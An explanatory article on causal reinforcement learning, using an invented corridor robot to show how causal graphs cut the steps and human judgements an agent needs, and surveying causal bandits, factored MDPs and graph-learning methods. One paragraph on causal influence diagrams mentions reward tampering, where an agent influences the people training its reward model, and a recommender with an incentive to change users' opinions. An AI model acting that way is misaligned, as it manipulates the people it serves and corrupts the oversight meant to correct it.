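# Causal structure as an aid to reinforcement learning from scarce feedback

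## Scarce feedback, reinforcement learning and causal models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trying them out. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Causal inference is a separate field, with roots in statistics, that studies how to tell causes from correlations and how to predict what an action will do. Causal reinforcement learning combines the two by giving the agent a model of which things in its environment affect which others, or by having the agent learn one.

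Causal models are usually brought into reinforcement learning to reduce the number of trials an agent needs. According to the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), ordinary agents need an enormous number of trials because they lack any basic understanding of the world and must each learn from scratch. An agent that knew which few things matter could perhaps skip most of those trials. Whether it would also need fewer human judgements of its work is a separate and harder question.

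### A robot, a key and a parcel

A small invented example introduces the vocabulary. A robot works in a corridor with a shelf at one end and a locked door at the other. A key and a parcel lie on the shelf, and the robot's task is to get the parcel into the room behind the door. Ten on/off variables describe the situation. Five concern the task: whether the robot is at the door (if not, it is at the shelf), whether it holds the key, whether the door is unlocked, whether the robot holds the parcel, and whether the parcel has reached the room. The other five are irrelevant to the task: whether it is working hours, whether the corridor light is on, whether a radio is playing, whether the battery is low, and whether the floor is wet.

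The robot has four actions. *Move* takes it to the other end of the corridor. *Grasp* picks up the key at the shelf, or the parcel if the robot already has the key. *Unlock* opens the door if the robot is there with the key, but the lock sticks at random four times in ten. *Deliver* puts the parcel through the open door. Every action except *move* does nothing if used in the wrong place. A delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and everything else earns 0.

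A state is one complete setting of the ten variables, so this world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and, with four actions, 4,096 state-action pairs. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the horizon is its number of steps. The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, which Deng and colleagues define by six components: the states, the actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the reward $R(s,a)$, the distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

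The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from then on:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The robot's shortest route is *grasp, grasp, move, unlock, deliver*. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a lock that turns at once, the single reward comes at the fifth step and the return from the start is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. Reinforcement learning is for agents that cannot calculate the best policy in advance because they do not know $P$ and $R$.

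### Three kinds of scarcity

Feedback can be scarce because an agent can take only a few steps in its environment. Every action of a physical robot takes time and wears out parts, and in a clinic a step is the treatment of a patient. Sample efficiency measures how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a given performance.

Non-zero rewards can also be rare when steps are plentiful. An untrained robot that chooses among the four actions at random completes the five-step route with probability (1/4)⁵ × 0.6, or about once in 1,700 five-step attempts. Every other attempt returns 0, whether the robot reached the open door without the parcel or paced up and down. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called sparse, and the robot learns little from most attempts.

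Human judgements are scarce for a different reason. Designers often cannot write the reward down at all. Suppose the robot's owners want it to deliver parcels *considerately*. They may be unable to define that, yet able to watch two recordings and say which they prefer. A learner can then fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour in place of a handwritten reward. Label efficiency measures how few such judgements it needs. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives recordings $A$ and $B$ total rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

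$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every recording's score doesn't change the probabilities. Each answer provides at most one bit of information about two whole recordings and doesn't show which moments decided it, so the learner may credit the wrong feature, such as the corridor light.

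Either of these budgets can change without the other. In a simulator, a million steps may cost almost nothing, while each comparison still takes a person a minute. A hospital that records survival as the reward needs no human comparisons, but its steps are very expensive. If a better training method cuts the robot's training from a million steps to 100,000 but its reward model still needs 2,000 comparisons, the method saves no human effort.

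### Arrows, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For the robot, the arrows run from one step to the next:

| Variable at the next step | Direct causes at the present step |
|---|---|
| At the door | At the door, action |
| Holds the key | Holds the key, at the door, action |
| Door unlocked | Door unlocked, at the door, holds the key, action |
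| Holds the parcel | Holds the parcel, at the door, holds the key, action |
| Parcel delivered | At the door, door unlocked, holds the parcel, action |
| Corridor light; radio | Working hours |
| Working hours; battery low; floor wet | Each one's own present value |

Most of the information in such a graph comes from the arrows it lacks. As Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, an arrow only allows for an influence, whereas a missing arrow rules one out. Leaving out an arrow from the radio to the door means claiming that the radio does not influence the door, which could be false.

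A structural causal model adds quantities to the causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as a set of variables inside the model, a set of outside noise variables, a probability distribution over that noise, and an equation $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$ for each inside variable, which computes its value from its direct causes $pa_i$ and its noise $u_i$. The door's equation makes it unlocked at the next step if it is unlocked now, or if the robot is at the door with the key, chooses *unlock*, and the noise term is "free", which has probability 0.6. If the lock stuck nine times in ten, the graph would be the same, but the model would give "free" a probability of 0.1.

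An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving the others unchanged, written $do(X = x)$. Suppose human operators drove the robot for a year, always in working hours, and nearly every delivery in their records happened with the corridor light on. Working hours are a confounder, a common cause that makes light and deliveries correlate although neither affects the other. Switching the light on at midnight, $do(\text{light} = \text{on})$, would therefore not cause a delivery.

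A counterfactual concerns a particular past case. Suppose that yesterday the robot chose *grasp, deliver, move, unlock, deliver*. It took the key, wasted the second step, opened the door at the fourth and had no parcel to put through it. Would it have succeeded if the second action had been *grasp*? *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to infer the noise from what happened, change the action, and recompute the outcome. The door opened, so the lock was free at step four, and the robot would have succeeded. A fresh attempt with the corrected actions would succeed only six times in ten. The two results differ because the counterfactual uses what the record shows about chance events yesterday. No experiment can test the counterfactual directly, since nobody can run yesterday again.

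### Acting and watching

When an agent learns from its own actions, those actions are interventions. The agent chooses each action using only the observed state and perhaps an independent random draw, so no hidden factor can influence both the action and the result. Deng and colleagues write this as $do(a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s))$, an intervention in which the policy $\pi$ replaces whatever used to determine the action.

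Logged data from somebody else lack that guarantee. Imagine that the operators could feel through a joystick whether the lock was sticking, and turned the key only when it was free. Nothing in the ten variables records what they felt. In their logs *unlock* works every time, while a robot that copies them will find that it works 60% of the time. The formulas that da Costa Cunha and colleagues give show where the error enters. With $u$ for the hidden factor, the average reward in the logs and the average reward from acting are

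$$E[R \mid s, a] = \sum_u E[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a),$$

$$E[R \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_u E[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s).$$

They differ only in the last term. The lock was stuck in 0% of the moments when an operator chose *unlock*, but in 40% of all moments. A bigger log of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

Confounding can make the worse of two treatments look better, as well as exaggerate a treatment's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, where a patient's age, scaled from 0 to 1, affects both the doctor's choice and the recovery. If everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover. If everyone received treatment 1, the figure would be lower by an amount $\Delta$, so 30% would recover if $\Delta$ were 10 percentage points. But the doctors give treatment 0 only to patients above 0.8, none of whom recover under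 either treatment. In the logs, recovery is therefore 0% for the better treatment and 37.5% for the worse one. An agent that learned from these records as though they were its own experiments would choose the worse treatment for everyone.

Such data are still worth having. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) notes that in driving and medicine, logs are often abundant but experiments are restricted, so interaction steps are again scarce.

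An agent that acts for itself can still learn false correlations. The robot intervenes only on its own action. It cannot control the corridor light, so its own experience may never separate the light from working hours. Its habits can also mislead it, an effect that da Costa Cunha and colleagues discuss as policy confounding. Once the robot always fetches the key before it moves to the door, it will find that standing at the door predicts success with *unlock*, and it may never discover that the key matters.

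### The 2021 proposal

Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares, a quantum computing researcher in Madrid who writes online as PabloAMC, posted a funding proposal, *A FLI postdoctoral grant application* (2021), on the forum LessWrong. It starts from value learning, in which an agent has to work out what a person wants while trying to bring it about. He suggested that adding causal structure might make such a system more robust in new environments, more interpretable, and "able to learn from scarce human interactions". He called the text a compilation of "half-baked research ideas" and said he was no expert on causal models.

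The argument for the last of those benefits is that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data and struggles with sparse feedback and long-term planning, so a causal perspective should help agents learn more efficiently from human preferences. But a robot that finds the key in fewer steps may still need just as many comparisons to learn what its owners like. In a later comment, PabloAMC gave a more relevant reason: nobody can observe human preferences directly, so they can act as a confounder. For example, an operator who hates noise will drive the robot slowly and also favour the quieter of two recordings. A learner that leaves this dislike out of its model may misread both the driving and the choice of recording.

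The proposal grew out of research on causal incentives. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, its researcher Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the working group behind it. The group's main tool is the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it is trying to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to identify which variables an optimal agent would respond to, and which ones it could use to raise its score. For example, a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, because they lie on a path from the posts to the clicks. Similarly, the robot in the corridor could use the key to raise its score, but not the sticking of the lock, because no action affects it. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, also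 by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, applies the method to reward tampering, which includes an agent influencing the people whose judgements train its reward model.

These incentive concepts describe optimal policies, so they don't indicate how many steps or judgements an agent needs to learn one. The claim about scarce feedback therefore needs support from elsewhere. Two months after the proposal, Hobbhahn and Seiler argued more explicitly in *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment* that causal models contain fewer connections to estimate, and that a change in the world requires retraining only a few of them. But they were writing about data in general, and they added that correlations are often good enough.

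### Three ways of having a graph

How much the robot has to learn depends largely on where the graph comes from. If an engineer gave it the complete table of arrows above, it would still have to learn how often the lock sticks, but it could get a rough estimate from a few dozen tries of one action.

More often the engineer knows only part of the causal structure. They may know that the key affects the door and that nothing the robot does will change the time of day, but not whether a low battery weakens the grip. Moreno Casares mostly had this case in mind. In his sketch, the agent receives an initial explicit graph, with one node representing human preferences, and then refines it.

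The robot might instead start with ten variables and no causal arrows between them. By watching, it will learn that the light and the radio tend to be on together. Those two variables alone could show exactly the same pattern whether the light switches on the radio, the radio switches on the light, or both follow a schedule. An experiment would distinguish these cases, but none of the robot's four actions operates either switch. A robot with only a camera has a harder task because it must first find the variables in the pixels, and as Moreno Casares warned, people may be unable to interpret the ones it finds.

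The literature often does not distinguish these cases. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues propose a general algorithm that takes a causal graph, "known or estimated", as one of its inputs and follows the same steps for both. Bareinboim and colleagues do list prior knowledge, learning from data, and ready-made templates as separate sources, but a template can be very weak. For example, every Markov decision process comes with a graph in which state and action point to the next state and the reward, and that graph contains nothing about keys or radios. Hobbhahn and Seiler even count a causal model that exists only implicitly in the weights of a neural network.

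A claim that a causal graph makes learning more efficient has to count the steps or human effort used to obtain the graph. If a graph cuts a robot's training from 50,000 steps to 5,000, but the robot took 60,000 steps to discover it, the robot has used 15,000 more steps than it would have without the graph. The graph saves steps overall only if the robot can reuse it for another task. A graph drawn by an engineer requires no robot steps, but it does require human input. At a minute per comparison, an engineer who spent an afternoon drawing the graph could have made about two hundred preference judgements instead.

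## How a known causal graph reduces what an agent must learn

Without a causal graph, an agent has to treat each of the corridor robot's 4,096 state-action pairs as a separate case and learn the probability of each of the 1,024 possible next states. Because these probabilities sum to 1, the agent only needs to estimate 1,023 of them for each pair. The full table therefore has 4,096 × 1,023 = 4,190,208 free probabilities.

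A causal graph breaks this table into small ones. Suppose that, given the present state and the action, chance acts on each of the ten variables separately. The probability of a next state is then a product,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{10} P_i(s'_i \mid pa_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the present values of the direct causes of variable $i$. A decision problem with this property is a factored Markov decision process. If each variable depends on two state variables and the action, its table has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rows. Each row needs one probability, because the variable is either on or off, so ten such tables need 160. The robot's actual graph is less regular and needs 130, with 32 rows for the lock but only 2 for the wet floor.

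The missing arrows account for only part of this saving. Ten tables that each used all ten variables and the action would need 40,960 probabilities, a hundredth as many as the full table, and the missing arrows reduce that to 160. The first reduction depends on assuming that chance acts separately on each variable, which can be false. If a power cut could switch off the light and the radio in the same step, multiplying the tables' probabilities would give the wrong answer.

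Smaller tables help because they let the robot pool its experience. The robot needs about 24 tries at the door with the key to estimate how often the lock turns, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. In the full table, the same lock appears in 128 rows, one for each setting of the seven variables that don't affect it. Estimating each row separately with the same precision would take about 3,000 tries.

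### From fewer probabilities to less lost reward

Theorists usually measure how efficiently an agent learns by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with acting optimally from the start. The best possible robot makes a delivery in six out of ten five-step attempts. A robot that always acts at random loses almost 0.6 deliveries per attempt, or about 600 over 1,000 attempts. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts because it never improves.

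A good algorithm's regret, or total loss, grows only with the square root of the number of steps $T$, so quadrupling the steps doubles the total loss and halves the average loss. For episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states, $A$ actions and no further structure, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the best achievable worst-case regret as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Getting the average loss per step below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $HSA/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which is proportional to the number of state-action pairs. Recent work has not removed this dependence. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves, with matching upper and lower bounds, that even an agent that can sample the outcome of any pair at will needs a number of samples that grows as $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$.

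In a factored problem, the number of rows in the small tables replaces $SA$ in the regret bound. Suppose there are $n$ variables, each with a table of $J$ rows. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves that, apart from a term for learning the reward, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{HJT}$ on some problem. The paper's own algorithm exceeds this bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{n}$. With $J = 16$ and $n = 10$, against 4,096 state-action pairs, the worst-case number of steps falls by a factor of between 26 and 256. For agents that run continuously, without episodes, *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) raises the lower bound by the same factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which suggests the smaller saving, a factor of 26.

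Both figures are far below the 26,000-fold drop in the number of probabilities. Counting parameters exaggerates the benefit of a graph because a good learner without one does not need all four million probabilities. It only has to learn how good each of the 4,096 pairs is, and rough estimates of the next-state probabilities are enough for that.

The benefit also disappears quickly as arrows are added. Rosenberg and Mansour's lower bound grows exponentially with the number of direct causes, because each extra on/off cause doubles the number of rows in a table. If the lock depended on all ten variables, its table would have 4,096 rows again.

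### One decision at a time: causal bandits

The simplest setting is the bandit, where the agent chooses one action, receives a reward and starts over. Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid (2016), in *Causal Bandits*, give the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can set one of the three high or low, or leave them all alone and observe. She wants to find the best intervention within a limited number of seasons.

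A farmer who ignored the causal graph would have to test all six interventions separately. With the graph, she can learn about three of them at once by observing a warm, nutrient-poor, wet field for a season without intervening. Because nothing affects both the weather variables and the crop, the average yield in naturally warm seasons equals the average yield when she makes the field warm. The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues uses half its rounds for observation and divides the rest among the interventions whose values rarely occur naturally.

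Their measure is simple regret, the expected gap between the best intervention and the one the algorithm finally recommends. With $n$ on/off causes, standard algorithms have a simple regret of at least order $\sqrt{n/T}$ after $T$ rounds. The causal algorithm achieves about $\sqrt{m/T}$, where $m$ is roughly the number of causes that are hard to observe in both positions, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If 50 causes are each on half the time, $m$ is 2 and the agent needs about 1/25 as many rounds. If all 50 are almost always off, $m$ is near 50 and the agent learns little from observing without intervening. In their simulations, the causal algorithm did worse than a standard one when $m$ was large, because it did not use the rewards observed so far to choose what to test next.

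For arbitrary graphs, Lattimore and colleagues use each round to evaluate every action. They weight each reward by how much more likely the observed values of its direct causes would have been under the action being evaluated. The agent must therefore know the probability of each setting of those causes under each action, as well as the graph. In a later paper also titled *Causal Bandits*, Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) showed that this knowledge is necessary in general, although a weaker assumption is enough in some cases.

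The benefit also depends on which arrows the agent knows. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) proved that knowing the whole graph over the non-reward variables does not improve the worst-case regret. Knowing which variables directly cause the reward can help, but sometimes even that doesn't. Suppose the reward depends on three of ten on/off variables. An agent that can set all ten at random has a one in eight chance of setting the three correctly, whether or not it knows which three they are. If it can set only three variables per round, it has 960 possible interventions to choose from, compared with 8 if it knows the causes. These results assume that there are no hidden variables, but they don't assume anything about how the reward depends on its causes. Knowing the graph might help more if the agent also knew, say, that the reward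 was linear.

### Many actions that work through a few variables

*Causal Markov Decision Processes* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) extended the approach to problems with many steps. In one of its examples, a company sends marketing emails and can vary the products, the wording, the purpose and the time of day. These choices affect purchases and loyalty only through a few variables that the company can observe but not set directly, such as the customer's interest in the product.

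Let $z$ be a setting of the intermediate variables, which are the direct causes of the next state and the reward. Then

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_z P(s' \mid s,z)\,P(z \mid s,a).$$

The algorithm, C-UCBVI, only has to learn the first factor. After each episode, it counts which states followed each combination of state and $z$, and estimates the transition probabilities from these counts. Working backwards from the last step, it gives each combination an optimistic value by adding a bonus to the estimated value. The bonus shrinks with the number of visits. The algorithm then averages these optimistic values using $P(z \mid s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest result. An email that nobody has sent can still get a sensible value, because other emails have already produced the same level of interest.

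C-UCBVI has regret of order $HS\sqrt{ZT}$, where $Z$ is the number of possible settings of $z$, so its bound does not depend on the number of actions, $A$. The comparable bound for the standard algorithm, UCBVI, is $H\sqrt{SAT}$, and the causal bound is smaller only if $SZ < A$. Against the best standard rate, $\sqrt{HSAT}$, the condition is $HSZ < A$. Lu and colleagues' bound therefore does not support their conclusion that the algorithm outperforms standard ones as long as $Z \le A$. Ten email features with four options each give about a million emails, so with 100 customer states and $Z = 8$ the causal algorithm has a much better guarantee. The corridor robot would gain nothing because it has only four actions.

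C-UCBVI also requires as inputs the possible actions, the identity of the direct causes, the reward for each state and setting of the causes, and the distribution $P(z \mid s,a)$ for every state and action. It does not need the other arrows. In the email example, a full table of $P(z \mid s,a)$ would contain 734 million free probabilities, while the part left to learn contains 79,200. Unless the larger table can be supplied in a compact form, the method mostly shifts work from the agent to whoever prepares its inputs.

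A second version, CF-UCBVI, also splits the state into $n$ variables. Its regret is of order $H\sum_i \sqrt{S_i\,S[I_i]\,ZT}$, where $S_i$ is the number of values of variable $i$ and $S[I_i]$ is the number of settings of the state variables that influence it. Ordinary factored methods perform poorly on the email problem because every feature of an email may affect every part of the customer's state.

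Lu and colleagues tested both causal algorithms in small simulated problems with $Z = 8$. As they raised the number of actions from 27 to 343, the causal algorithms' regret after 5,000 episodes stayed roughly stable, while the regret of UCBVI and an ordinary factored method rose. CF-UCBVI did best throughout. The problems matched the assumptions exactly, so the experiments confirm the theory but don't show how often real problems have this form.

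### When the engineer knows only some of the arrows

An engineer can more easily list a few causal arrows they are sure of than supply complete probability tables. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) introduces C-PSRL, an algorithm designed for this case. It takes a partial graph and a limit $c$ on how many direct causes any variable can have.

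For each variable, C-PSRL first lists every set of direct causes that includes the known causes and stays within the size limit. For the robot's lock, with a limit of four causes chosen from the ten variables and the action, there are 562 sets. If the engineer knows that the key and the robot's position both matter, 46 remain. C-PSRL initially gives each variable's listed sets equal weight, and for each set it starts with a flat distribution over the transition probabilities.

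At the start of each episode, the agent builds a complete causal graph by drawing one set of causes for each variable according to the current weights. It then draws transition probabilities for that graph, computes the best policy for the resulting model, and follows that policy in the real environment for the episode. Afterwards, it updates the probabilities from the observed transitions and shifts weight towards the sets of causes that predicted them well. A robot that draws a graph in which the radio affects the lock may waste an episode on the radio, but the results make it less likely to draw that graph again.

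Mutti and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret, which is an average over problems drawn from the initial distribution and not a worst case. After $K$ episodes it is of order

$$\left(H^{5/2}\,v^{1+c/2}\,n + \sqrt{H\,2^{d-\eta}}\right)\sqrt{K},$$

where $v$ is the number of values each variable can take, $n$ the number of state variables, and $d$ the number of state and action variables together. The term on the left is the cost of learning the transition probabilities once the graph is right. It grows exponentially with the number of direct causes, as the lower bounds require. The term on the right is the cost of finding the graph. It contains the prior knowledge $\eta$, the number of direct causes that the engineer has supplied for every variable. Mutti and colleagues summarise it as $\sqrt{K/2^\eta}$, so two more known causes per variable halve it. That short form leaves out the factor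 $2^d$, which doubles with each additional variable.

$\eta$ depends only on the variable the engineer knows least about. In the corridor, the battery has only one direct cause, so $\eta$ cannot exceed 1 however much the engineer knows about the lock. The algorithm still uses the extra arrows, but they do not improve the theorem's guarantee.

The experiments show a clearer benefit. In randomly generated problems with six on/off state variables and three action variables, Mutti and colleagues gave C-PSRL at least two causes of each state variable. Over 500 episodes, its regret was far below that of the same method without a graph and close to that of a version that knew the full graph. They also used a standard task in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid. On a 3 × 3 grid, the method without a graph eventually learned a good policy too. On a 5 × 5 grid, C-PSRL had found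 a good policy after 400 episodes, while the regret of the method without a graph was still growing at a constant rate.

The bound doesn't explain these results. With the numbers from the random problems ($H = 100$, $v = 2$, $c = 5$, $n = 6$, $d = 9$) and ignoring constants, the left-hand term is about 6.8 million. The right-hand term is 113 with the known arrows and 226 without them. By this formula, prior knowledge would make almost no difference until a problem had more than forty variables. The total also far exceeds the largest possible loss over 500 episodes, which is 50,000. The theorem shows that regret eventually grows more slowly than time, but the evidence that a partial graph saves steps in these very small problems is experimental.

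### What the guarantees take for granted

Most of this theory leaves out hidden common causes. C-PSRL assumes there are none, and Lu and colleagues set the issue aside. An agent that learns only from its own actions is fairly safe from the bias they cause, but these algorithms may also use data from elsewhere. The obvious source for $P(z \mid s,a)$ is a log of past decisions, which may have the same bias as the operators' logs. Correcting that bias takes further assumptions. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers airline records in which holidays raise both prices and sales, and assumes that fuel costs affect demand only through ticket prices. Lattimore and colleagues point out that with hidden variables, even unlimited observational data may not determine the required probabilities.

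A missing arrow can do more harm than a superfluous one. A superfluous arrow from the radio to the lock doubles the lock's table from 32 rows to 64, which wastes data but leaves the estimates correct. The lock turns only when the robot is at the door, so if the engineer omits the arrow from the robot's position to the lock, the model uses one success rate for both ends of the corridor. It then assigns the same value to unlocking at the shelf and walking to the door as to doing these steps in the right order, and more data can't correct the error.

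Mutti and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong partial graph to future work. *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* (Bilodeau, Wang and Roy, 2022) offers a partial remedy for bandits, an algorithm that does not require knowing whether the observed variables carry all of an action's influence on the outcome. The algorithm benefits when they do, and loses much less than earlier causal algorithms when they do not.

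The bounds also count environment steps, not computation. Rosenberg and Mansour note that finding the best policy can take exponentially long even when the factored model is small. Their analysis, like earlier ones, assumes a planner that solves this problem. C-PSRL needs such a planner before every episode. C-UCBVI computes a value for every action in every state, so a million emails still require a million evaluations per state, although they no longer add to the regret. Approximate planners exist, but the proofs of these guarantees assume exact ones.

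Lu and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the reward function, and say that dropping this assumption poses no real difficulty. That is plausible within their framework. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) gives a bound in which learning the rewards adds a separate term, which is usually the smaller one because it lacks the factor $H$. But the learner in that paper receives a numerical reward after every step. Rosenberg and Mansour make the even stronger assumption that the agent sees each component of the reward separately. A person who compares two recordings provides neither kind of feedback, so none of these bounds covers the number of comparisons a reward model needs.

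### Waiting for the first reward

A graph of the dynamics does not show where the reward is. In the long period before its first delivery, the untrained robot can learn how to pick up the key and how often the lock sticks, since learning these things does not require a reward. With the graph it learns them sooner and can then reach distant states on purpose, but it still has no reason to deliver the parcel.

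Optimistic algorithms such as C-UCBVI encourage an agent to try untried options by giving them the highest possible value, a method related to the exploration bonuses used in larger systems. A causal graph can reduce the number of options to try, and the arrows into the reward, which show what the reward depends on, matter most. The reward for a delivery depends on the robot's position, the door, the parcel and the action, which together have 32 combinations. A robot that knows this needs to test only those combinations, and it can use its model of the dynamics to reach them. If it knows only the dynamics, it cannot rule out a reward that also requires the radio to be on and the floor to be dry, so in the worst case it has to test all 4,096 state-action pairs.

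Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, state a lower bound that seems to make this precise. They say that an agent that observes rewards with probability $p$ needs at least on the order of $SA/(p\varepsilon^2)$ samples to distinguish reward functions that differ by $\varepsilon$ in expected return. They acknowledge that this is a different kind of sparsity. The corridor robot always sees its reward, which is nearly always 0, whereas their agent often sees no reward signal.

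The proof does not establish the stated bound either. It uses $SA$ possible reward functions, each with a reward at a single state-action pair, and relies on the agent having to find the right pair. This supports a bound of order $SA/p$. The extra factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ normally comes from averaging out noise, but the rewards here have no noise, so observing the reward once is enough. The proof also includes the claim that the optimal values of any two of these functions differ by exactly $\varepsilon$, but they are equal if the two rewarded pairs are equally easy to reach.

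A simple argument gives a weaker result. Suppose the rewarded pair is equally likely to be any of the $SA$ pairs. In $N$ steps the agent observes about $Np$ rewards, so it can check at most about $Np$ pairs. For an even chance of success it must check about half of the $SA$ pairs, which takes roughly $SA/(2p)$ steps.

This version also applies to human feedback if a person rates a fraction $p$ of the robot's steps. Asking for ratings less often increases the number of steps, but the number of ratings stays at about $SA/2$, or 2,048 for the robot. A perfect model of the dynamics would not reduce that number, but knowing the direct causes of the reward would reduce it to about 16, since only 32 combinations remain. The calculation assumes that the ratings of single steps are exact and that there are no other clues about what the person wants. Comparisons of whole recordings do not provide such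 ratings.

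## Where the causal graph comes from and what errors in it cost

C-PSRL starts from causal links that an engineer has drawn. An agent can also test for links in its own experience, train a world model (a learned predictor of the next state) with a penalty for using many inputs, or get a graph from a language model. These sources differ in what they require and tend to go wrong in different ways.

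| Source of the graph | What it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A person's time and variables with clear meanings | Leaves out an influence nobody thought of |
| Statistical tests | Many varied steps and a record of every relevant variable | Misses influences that rarely matter |
| Sparsity penalty | Many varied steps and a well-chosen penalty | Drops rare influences and keeps frequent coincidences |
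| Language model | A written description of the environment | Proposes plausible arrows that are false in this environment |

Experts do best where people already understand the mechanism, as with keys and locks. In robotics, experts often write the mechanism as differential equations. Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, point out that such equations take a long time to derive and are hard to adapt when their assumptions change.

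### Why observation leaves several graphs possible

Statistical methods look for variables that stop helping to predict each other once something else is known. Suppose each entry in a log recorded the state of the corridor light, the state of the radio and whether it was working hours, and the entries were made at unconnected moments. Among entries from working hours alone, the correlation between light and radio would disappear. This is consistent with the true graph, in which working hours affect both the light and the radio. It is equally consistent with a chain in which the light affects working hours and working hours affect the radio, or with the same chain reversed. A longer log would not show which of the three graphs is correct.

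The number of candidate graphs also grows very fast with the number of nodes. The corridor problem has 21 nodes: ten variables now, the same ten at the next step, and the action. In general, 21 nodes can form more than 10⁷⁹ graphs without loops, according to a formula that Murillo-González and colleagues quote.

Time order rules out most of these graphs. If no node affects another within a single step, every arrow runs from one of the eleven nodes at the current step to one of the ten at the next. That leaves 110 possible arrows, all with a known direction, and a learner can check each one separately.

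Common causes remain a problem. The light's current state predicts the radio's next state because both follow working hours. If a test controls for current working hours, the light adds nothing to the prediction, and the test correctly leaves the arrow out. But if nobody recorded working hours, and the light and radio each followed them imperfectly, the light would still improve the prediction and the test would add a false arrow.

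The agent's actions are interventions, so a test gives reliable results for the causal arrows that start from them. The agent can also deliberately depart from its usual behavior, for example by trying to open a lock without its key.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, prove that perfect tests on ideal interventional data would identify a single graph. They warn that random actions rarely produce such data in long tasks, because the agent seldom reaches the later stages. Their algorithm, GRADER, therefore repeatedly plans with the current graph, retests the graph's arrows on the enlarged data, and retrains its world model. A better graph should help the agent get further into the task, where it can collect the data its tests need.

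### Causal Dynamics Learning

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, built such a test into a neural world model. Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL) collects transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. For each variable, it trains a network to predict the next value from the action and all current variables, both with every input visible and with one hidden. Because a mask hides the input, the corridor robot would need only ten networks, one per variable, instead of one for every pair.

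CDL then measures how much each input improves the prediction, using a quantity called conditional mutual information. For present variable $i$ and next variable $j$ it is

$$\text{CMI}^{ij} = E\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t \setminus s^i_t,\, a_t)}\right],$$

where $s_t \setminus s^i_t$ means the present state without variable $i$. The value is zero if the variable adds nothing. CDL keeps the arrow from $i$ to $j$ if the value exceeds a threshold.

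For the arrow from the key to the lock, suppose the robot has the key in half of its attempts to open a locked door, and nothing else in the state shows whether it does. If the network receives the key as an input, it predicts success with probability 60% when the robot has the key and 0% when it doesn't. Without that input, it always predicts 30%. The average gain from including the key is about 0.27 in these attempts. At every other moment the key makes no difference to the lock, so the gain is zero. If the attempts make up 10% of the data, the overall value is 0.027 and the arrow passes a threshold of 0.02, but if they make up 5%, the value is 0.014 and CDL deletes a true arrow.

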